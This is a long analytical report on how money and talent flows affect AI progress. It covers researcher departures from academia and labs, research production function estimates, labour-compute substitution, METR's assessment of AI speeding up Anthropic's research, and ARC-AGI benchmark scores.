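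Academics who move to industry also publish less. Akcigit and colleagues compared them with similar academics who moved to another university. Three years after the move, those in industry published about 64% fewer papers and obtained about six times as many patents. Comparing only people who changed jobs helps separate the effect of industry from the effect of moving.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu estimate the total loss at about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (2026). This is small compared with the number of submissions to a single large conference such as NeurIPS, but companies tend to hire unusually successful researchers. The study found that having a paper accepted at a leading AI conference raised an author's chance of moving to a top company within three years by 2 to 6 percentage points, compared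 with similar authors whose papers were rejected.

Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, argues that losing researchers to companies with closed models will make it harder for Western countries to compete with China's open models. Before joining Meta, Koyejo supervised a Stanford student who developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. But industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, according to the United Nations University.

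The loss may matter more for governing AI than for building it. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), Bharat Chandar and Kevin Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, argue that knowledge of AI is becoming concentrated in a "Silicon Tower". People inside the labs use models months before the public does. If professors and students keep joining the labs, there will be fewer independent experts who understand what the labs are building. Tiku reports a related worry that corporate funding could distort the research of economists who advise on policy.

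Governments have gained only a little expertise of their own. Stanford HAI's figures imply that nine new AI PhDs took government jobs in 2024, up from two in 2021. Professors who join a lab may still advise governments, and may know more than before, but they are less free to criticise their employer and may be unable to share what they know.

### Researchers who leave over safety

Other researchers left AI companies in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly criticised its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns, according to Curi. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes leaving after trying to stop the company from signing an AI deal with the Pentagon. In October, Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, urged people who prioritise safety to leave the frontier labs.

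That month OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Because they were fired, their departures should not count as resignations over safety.

The known departures are few compared with hiring. OpenAI added almost 400 people in the first ten months of 2023, and Discovery Loop received thousands of applications within a day of its launch. Labs don't publish figures on why people leave, and some may resign quietly. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have objected publicly by signing a petition called "pacing the frontier", many more than are known to have resigned.

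Researchers who stay can use the threat of leaving to influence their company. Curi reports that OpenAI staff say they helped push the company towards accepting more regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says it bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. Labs can replace most people who resign, but would find it much harder to replace a large group of senior researchers who left together.

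When researchers leave a lab over safety, AGI research doesn't necessarily slow. If the people most concerned about safety leave and others replace them, the lab may keep its pace and do less safety research. Those who leave may also start their own lab. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and their company now competes with OpenAI for researchers and chips.

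## How much progress extra money and extra people buy

A surge gives the frontier labs more researchers and more research compute. Economists estimate how much faster AI then improves using a research production function, a formula for how much progress a given amount of labour and research compute yields. Most versions for AI adapt Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Under plausible assumptions about quantities that nobody has measured well, suddenly doubling the number of researchers puts AI only a few months ahead of where it would have been.

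### Building the formula

Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, a lab needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Researchers (L) and research compute (E) together produce research effort:

research effort = E^(1−a) × L^a

The weight on labour, a, is between 0 and 1. If a is 0.55, then 1% more researchers add about 0.55% to research effort, and 1% more research compute adds about 0.45%. Doubling only one of them less than doubles research effort. Economists call this the Cobb-Douglas form. METR (2026) notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes something similar for labour and compute.

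Doubling research effort can produce less than twice as many discoveries, because people working on the same problems at the same time often duplicate each other's work. The formula accounts for this by raising research effort to a power k. If k is 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to make twice as many discoveries.

Past discoveries also affect the next ones. The number b describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, constant effort raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If b is 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of the total. Putting the pieces together gives

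dA/dt = c × A^(1−b) × (E^(1−a) × L^a)^k

where dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A turns this into a growth rate, gA:

gA = c × (E^(1−a) × L^a)^k ÷ A^b

Research effort pushes the growth rate up, and the stock of ideas already found pulls it down. If gE and gL are the growth rates of research compute and researchers, the part above the division sign grows at the rate k((1−a)gE + a gL), and the part below it grows at b × gA. When the top grows faster than the bottom, progress speeds up, but then A rises faster and the bottom catches up. The growth rate settles where the two are equal:

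gA = (k/b)((1−a)gE + a gL)

In the long run, the speed of progress depends on how fast the inputs grow, not on how large they are. If a surge raises inputs to a higher level and they then grow at their old rate, progress speeds up for a while and stays permanently ahead of where it would have been. A lasting speedup requires inputs to keep growing faster. If they stopped growing, progress would slow gradually. With b at 1, a pace of 3.5-fold a year would fall to about 1.7-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after three.

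The ratio k/b, which economists call the returns to research, determines how much long-run progress a given growth in inputs produces. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains that this ratio combines the growing difficulty of finding new ideas with the loss from people "stepping on toes".

### What one doubling of researchers buys

Suppose a surge doubles the number of researchers once, and everything then grows as before. If a is 0.55 and k/b is 1, efficiency will eventually be 2^(a × k/b) = 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times what it would have been without the surge.

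Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, the 1.46-fold gain from doubling the number of researchers equals 3.7 months of algorithmic progress. Training compute is growing too, and if it grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows nearly 16-fold and the same gain equals only about 1.7 months of progress.

This would be a very large surge, because the example needs a doubling on top of the growth that would have happened anyway. OpenAI took about ten months to double its staff in 2023, a year of rapid hiring.

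The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year and training compute growth at 4.5-fold.

| Assumption | Final gain in efficiency | Months of algorithmic progress | Months of effective compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: a = 0.55, k/b = 1 | 1.46-fold | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Labour matters less: a = 0.33 | 1.26-fold | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Lower returns: k/b = 0.5 | 1.21-fold | 1.8 | 0.8 |
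| Higher returns: k/b = 1.25 | 1.61-fold | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Research compute doubles too | 2-fold | 6.6 | 3.0 |

Doubling the researchers is still worth 3.7 months of algorithmic progress if efficiency grows tenfold a year. Researchers usually estimate k/b by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort grows 3.5-fold a year, k/b is then about 1.84, and doubling the researchers roughly doubles efficiency. If k/b were 1, efficiency would rise by a factor of only 1.46, which is worth two months. The gain in months of algorithmic progress therefore depends on the weight on labour and on how fast research effort normally grows. Doubling the researchers gives the field the research effort it would have had about four months later.

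The gain also takes time to arrive. If k and b are both 1, efficiency is about 1.33 times what it would have been after one year and 1.43 times after two. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months, because compute grows so quickly. But *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for k and 0.32 for b. With those values the final gain is larger, at 1.61-fold, but the gain after one year is only 1.18-fold. The ratio of k to b is enough to calculate the final gain, but forecasting what a surge does within two years also requires their separate values.

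Extra money also buys less research when input prices rise. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the growth of research effort by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of spending. If a lab's research budget rises by 50% and its input prices by 10%, it gets about 36% more research. With k/b at 1, that is worth three months of algorithmic progress, rather than the four expected from the budget increase alone. No ready-made price index fits this calculation, because the price of compute falls rapidly and researchers' pay does not.

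### How hard ideas are to find elsewhere

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results in several industries. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 7% a year (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2020). Chips kept improving at a steady rate because the industry kept adding researchers, as the formula predicts.

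Bloom and colleagues estimate k/b at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Estimating Idea Production*. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research inputs by 5.15%, a ratio of about 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random fluctuations gave about 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056 assuming that extra research never slows progress.

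Erdil and colleagues also found a serious weakness in the estimate of 0.32. Research inputs and productivity both rose so steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, that the 66 usable years of data are about as informative as three independent years for separating k from b. The fit could not even rule out that k is zero, which would mean that research spending, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity. Few people believe that, but the estimate depends on assuming in advance that this measure of research drives growth.

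Economists also disagree about the interpretation. In an example from an essay published by the OECD, research effort stays constant and crop yields rise by the same absolute amount each year, so annual percentage growth slows from 1.5% to 1.0%. Bloom and colleagues would count this as ideas getting harder to find, but others point out that the same effort still produces the same increase in yields.

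Older studies, many of which count patents, disagree widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu et al., 2022) collects their estimates, which range from 0.10 to 0.85 for k. Some estimates of b are close to zero or negative, and a negative b would mean that ideas get easier to find as knowledge accumulates.

None of these results transfers easily to AI. If k/b were 0.25 in AI research, tripling inputs every year would improve algorithms by only about a third each year, far less than any of the usual estimates of the actual improvement.

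### Estimates for AI

In *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Tamay Besiroglu fitted a growth model to machine learning data and found that the benefit of each additional researcher was falling rapidly. The field has still kept up its pace because the number of researchers and the amount of compute have grown much faster than in most industries.

Later estimates of k/b for AI are much higher than the one for the US economy. GATE uses a value of about 1.25 for software, taken from Erdil and colleagues, whose work covers areas such as computer vision and computer chess. It allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in b.

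Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried two methods of estimating k/b in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The first measured research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. The central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, and for language models the whole 90% range was above 1, but all the estimates were very uncertain.

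Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025, when its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They took algorithmic progress in language models to be about threefold a year. To combine compute and staff, they weighted each by its share of research spending, because a company that minimises its costs in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to how much it contributes. They guessed that compute took 59% to 75% of that spending and settled on 67%, which leaves a weight of about 0.33 for labour. They estimated k/b at about 0.95.

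Cunningham and colleagues made a simpler calculation. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and both headcount and research compute also triple, k/b is 1 whatever the weights are. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. This agrees with the weight of 0.33, and with the finding of Besiroglu and colleagues that research in two areas of computer vision relied more on capital than traditional research does. The starting case above, with a weight of 0.55, is therefore probably generous to new researchers. (Whitfill and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill for a weight of 0.67 on labour, but this appears to be the weight on compute.)

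How a lab divides its spending shows what it believes about the value of its inputs, and the lab may be wrong. Pay is also hard to measure when much of it is stock that has risen greatly in value since the company granted it.

The agreement on a k/b of about 1 is only limited support for that value, because the estimates share some data and have the same gaps. One gap is research done outside the labs. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique from computer vision that became part of the transformer. A measure that counts only language researchers, or only OpenAI's staff, leaves that work out. Research inputs have probably grown more slowly outside the labs than inside them. If total inputs doubled each year while efficiency tripled, k/b would be about 1.6.

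Nobody knows the speed of algorithmic progress precisely either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governing AI, cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold a year. The 3.5-fold estimate from Whitfill and colleagues has a 95% confidence interval from about twofold to 37-fold. The top of the published range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any before them. It found that the compute needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the first stage of training. This is how fast followers reduce the compute needed to match a known result. Since they can copy methods and learn from the leaders' models, it probably overstates how fast research advances the frontier.

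The formula also leaves out data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats "algorithmic progress" as partly a misnomer, because better training data also raises efficiency. A lab can improve its models without discovering anything by spending new money on expert-written examples or practice tasks. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public estimates of how much labs spend on data.

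### Whether people can stand in for compute

Researchers disagree about whether clever work can make up for missing experiments when a lab has plenty of people but few chips. The Cobb-Douglas form assumes a middle position.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far a company changes its mix of inputs when their relative prices change. If researchers' pay rises by 10% relative to the price of compute, and labs respond by using 20% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A value above 1 means the inputs replace each other fairly easily. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how useful the other is. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra compute. The Cobb-Douglas production function has an elasticity of 1.

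The main attempt to measure how well compute can substitute for labour in AI research produced two opposite answers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For one estimate, they compared research compute per employee with the ratio of pay to the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to labour over the decade, and the labs shifted their spending strongly towards it. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so on this measure compute and labour are good substitutes.

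In their second version, Whitfill and Wu used the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can afford as the input. They did this because researchers often need to test ideas at close to the size of the largest models, and those models keep growing. Chips got cheaper, but frontier models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than pay. Labs still spent a larger share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

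Neither result is reliable. If the first version were right, adding the size of frontier models to the calculation should have changed little, but it reversed the result. Poor data affects the second version more. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that each lab's research compute was a third of its training compute every year. Under that assumption, each lab could always run the same number of frontier experiments, so the result depends on how headcount changed. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and similar sources. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

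Much of this uncertainty doesn't matter for a surge in hiring, though. The table below shows how much research effort rises when the number of researchers grows but research compute stays fixed, with an initial weight of 0.55 on labour.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.52-fold | 41-fold |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.46-fold | 13-fold |
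| 0.83 | 1.45-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.09-fold | 1.09-fold |

Doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect whether the elasticity is 0.83 or 2.58. The difference becomes large only when labour grows enormously, as it might if AI systems did the research. Using the value of 0.83, Tom Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. A hiring surge never gets near that limit. New people add almost nothing only if the inputs are close to perfect complements, as in the second version from Whitfill and Wu.

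Other evidence supports something close to the view that compute is the bottleneck. Experiments and other development work take about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute, so the company evidently doesn't think its researchers can find good algorithms by reasoning alone. The benefits of new algorithms also seem to depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that, for the first long stage of training, efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If the best ideas work only in very large models, researchers without large amounts of compute can neither find them nor use them. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that labs may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models, and that they might look for different methods if compute were scarce.

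On the other side, people who think ideas are the bottleneck argue that good researchers need fewer experiments because they can choose them better, run them on small models and predict the results at full size. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better algorithms have reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a lab can run more experiments with the compute it has. Whitfill and Wu's second version replies that better algorithms also make frontier models more powerful for the same compute. If the models used in experiments have to become more powerful at the same rate, a lab can run no more experiments than before.

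Some historical evidence supports the ideas side. The labs' compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude. If compute and researchers were strict complements, one of them should have become nearly worthless along the way, but neither did. This argument is much weaker if progress depends on near-frontier experiments, because the number of those per researcher has changed far less.

The labs have paid heavily for both star researchers and short-term compute, which suggests that both are scarce. The scarcer of the two probably changes over time. Labs can hire from one another within weeks, but new data centres take years to build. Extra researchers may therefore add least early in a surge, while they wait for chips, and more once the chips arrive.

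The formula also has a weakness that affects both sides, which is that it sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that with infinitely many researchers it predicts infinite progress immediately, even though experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. This error is probably small for a doubling, but it makes the formula least reliable for the largest and most sudden surges.

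Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

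## How money now buys research labour from AI systems

AI agents now supply a growing share of the research labour that the formula in the previous section attributes to people. An agent told to test an idea can edit the code, start the experiment, read the results and try a variation. A lab with spare chips can get more of this work within minutes by running more copies of the agent, whereas training a new researcher takes years. When a better model arrives, the lab can upgrade every copy at once.

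According to figures published by OpenAI, its researchers logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift in mid-August 2026 (Tunguz, 2026, *Is the 3x AI Productivity Gain just a Computer that Never Sleeps?*). The computing power for this cost up to $2.5 million a year per researcher. An hour of an agent's work may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI's research labour has quadrupled.

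AI agents run on the same chips as experiments, and they already use a noticeable share of Anthropic's research compute. Money therefore buys AI labour quickly only when chips are available.

Coding is the part of research where AI does most of the work. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude writes over 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76% of the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This gain on one test does not speed up research by as much, because researchers also have to decide what to try and wait for the results.

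### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on AI's contribution is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had a small team at the company from 12 August to 29 October, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

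Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, but the removals leave readers relying heavily on METR's judgement.

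The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one number, and Anthropic keeps its own version. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The estimate also depends on which models are included. Adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models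 to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

After also weighing the confidential evidence, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, and those gains may not carry over fully to open-ended work.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July.

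METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

The assessment covers hiring in less detail. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. If METR's guess is right, hiring and all other non-AI causes together account for only 20% of the speed-up in recent months, so the researcher was wrong about that period. Hiring may still have been important in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

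### How much faster researchers work

To double the pace of progress, AI has to raise researchers' output much more than twofold. Cotra notes that effective compute depends on training compute as well as algorithms, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Finding those improvements also takes compute for experiments. If labour and research compute matter equally, and research compute keeps growing at its old rate, labour has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the increase needed by late 2026 at about tenfold, with a wide margin of error.

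Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal emoji polls on the company's Slack in October, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The match with Cotra's estimate could easily be a coincidence, since either number could be several times too high or too low.

People are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools and people's skill at using them have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown probably no longer applies. But the misjudgement is still a reason to distrust the polls.

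METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would have understated the benefit. Developers who ran several agents at once also couldn't say reliably how long each task had taken. AI's effect is therefore getting harder to measure with a randomised trial as AI becomes more useful.

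Anthropic's staff surveys also have weaknesses. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the wording was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a March survey, the median respondent claimed a fourfold increase in output. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt took this to mean that AI was as useful to Anthropic as if its technical staff could fit four hours of work into every hour, which he thought very unlikely at the time.

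In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR estimated that if coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code would raise total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold.

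Kwa found that the estimated rise in output barely depends on how well extra code can replace other work. If it replaces other work badly, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it for the total amount of code to rise eightfold, and they would have gained a lot of time for everything else. If it replaces other work well, they would spend most of their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed would explain the same total. Over a broad range of assumptions, output rises between 2.75- and 2.91-fold.

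The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines to do the same job, and researchers may ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, Kwa's estimate falls to around twofold. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5-fold from coding agents alone, and help with reading, planning and analysis would add to that.

Faster coding can also create delays elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracked 300 million work events at 718 firms and compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents raised programmers' productivity more than they raised the firms' software output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A frontier lab may accept rougher code for a quick experiment than a bank would for its payment system, so the lab's delays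 may be smaller.

The estimates measure different things, which explains some of the spread:

| What increased at Anthropic | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8-fold | Company count, second quarter of 2026 |
| Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | About 2.5-fold | Kwa's calculation from the code count |
| Employees' own output | 4-fold | Median answer in a March 2026 survey |
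| Employees' own speed | About 12-fold | Slack polls, October 2026 |
| Research labour needed to double progress | About 10-fold | Cotra's calculation |
| Rate of improvement in models | About 2-fold | METR's overall judgement |

### Dividing the credit between AI and compute

Anthropic's research compute grew at the same time as its use of agents. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), the economics researcher Karthik Tadepalli argues that METR credited AI with acceleration that came from this compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that does not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments.

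Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Suppose AI makes a lab's researchers four times as productive. Each extra chip is then worth more to the lab, because its researchers have more ideas ready to test than chips to test them on. If the price of compute does not rise as the lab buys more, its best choice is to quadruple research compute as well. Progress then becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 4^0.55 (about 2.1) and compute a factor of 4^0.45 (about 1.9).

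On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%, whatever the size of the increase. If METR's 80% is split in the same proportions, AI accounts for about 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%, while other causes still account for the remaining 20%.

The argument depends on how much extra compute a lab would buy. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, describes Tadepalli's test of this. If compute gets more expensive as the lab buys more, the lab buys less and AI's share of the credit rises. But for that share to reach 80%, the cost of an extra unit would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If people and compute are hard to substitute for each other, the lab needs the chips even at high prices, and AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with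 each doubling.

A lab might also be slow to move compute into research. AI could earn 80% only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because the company constantly reviews how it uses its chips.

Anthropic's spending suggests that the adjustment was fairly small. If its compute spending had kept growing about fourfold a year, as it did from 2023 to 2025, it would have reached about $32 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The actual rate was close to $40 billion, about a quarter more. The share of compute used for research and development also rose, from about 60% in 2025 to over two-thirds in the first half of 2026. Together, these changes put research compute at roughly 1.4 times its earlier trend.

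If AI raised research labour 2.5-fold, as Kwa estimates, Tadepalli's formula gives AI 77% of the combined credit. If it raised labour tenfold, as Cotra estimates, AI gets 89%. Those shares would be about 62% to 71% of the whole acceleration, which is less than METR's guess but well above Tadepalli's 44%. The calculation is rough because it combines press reports with company filings and measures spending instead of chips. Compute prices rose in 2026, so research compute probably grew less than spending did, which would make AI's share larger.

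A lower weight on labour could instead reduce AI's share of the credit. When a lab makes the full adjustment, AI's share of the combined credit for AI and compute equals the weight on labour. Estimates based on lab spending put that weight closer to a third than to 0.55. With a weight of 0.33 and full adjustment, AI would get only about 26% of the acceleration and compute 54%.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute, so METR could reasonably credit AI with both. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute, and the post argues that such limits would work better than METR's figure implies. The distinction matters less for a surge in funding, since the same money pays for the agents and the experiments.

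### What new recruits still contribute

The value of hiring another researcher depends on whether agents multiply people's work or replace it. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and its agents have raised its research labour tenfold. If new recruits can direct agents as well as everyone else, hiring 100 of them adds 10% to the lab's labour and, with labour weighted at 0.55, about 5% to its research effort. If the agents work independently, they supply as much labour as 9,000 extra researchers, so the same 100 recruits add only 1% to labour and about 0.5% to research effort.

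In autumn 2026, Anthropic was closer to the first situation. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described early signs that this might change. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but now they try far more. Another said the team was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

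Recruits who can choose good experiments or spot a misleading result still have a lot to offer, but those whose main skill is turning other people's ideas into code have less. Many newcomers used to start with that work. If labs hire fewer newcomers, fewer people will gain the experience needed to direct agents well.

Research could keep getting faster even if hiring stopped. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a field with a fixed number of people and chips, in which better AI takes over more research tasks and needs less compute for those it already does. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was how quickly AI becomes more efficient, one of the quantities that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

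## How enthusiasm can slow research

In the research production function, every extra researcher and chip increases output, even if only slightly. But a surge also affects which ideas people pursue, whether anyone notices a new one and how much labs publish, and it can end in a crash that drives researchers away. For enthusiasm to delay AGI overall, the losses from these effects would have to outweigh everything the extra money and people contribute.

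### Concentration on one approach

In June 2024 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Dwarkesh Patel (*Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*) that OpenAI had probably set AGI back by five to ten years. He said it had led other labs to stop publishing their best research and had started a burst of hype around large language models that "sucked the oxygen out of the room". Money and people that could have gone to other approaches went to language models, which he saw as leading away from AGI.

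Chollet thought that language models store an enormous number of small solution methods and retrieve whichever one fits the question. More training data adds methods and makes the model useful for more tasks. On this view, the added data does not improve the model's ability to work out a new method when no stored one fits, which is what Chollet means by intelligence.

In 2019 Chollet published a test of it, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of symbols. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet said average people scored about 85%. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5%.

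Chollet told Patel he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% six months later. His analysis of the result, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), calls o3 a "genuine breakthrough", though not AGI. He argued that enlarging GPT-4 could not have produced this score and that it came from a new idea, since o3 appeared to search through many possible chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles. The top score cost about $4,560 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

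In 2025, Chollet still held in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, the first long stage of training, had "plateaued on true generalization". ARC Prize, the foundation he started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, had meanwhile released a harder set of puzzles. In March 2026 it added ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal.

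The ARC-AGI-2 figures below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The ARC-AGI-3 figures come from The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: 5% | o3, December 2024: 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner, 2025: 24.03% | Contest winner, 2026: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.8: 1.5% | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: 30.2%; GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 62.7% or 99.9% |

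GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. One harness kept only the notes Astra chose to write. The other also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and Astra scored 99.9% with it. Constantin (2026) credits the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but even the lower score was twice that of the leading model in July. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

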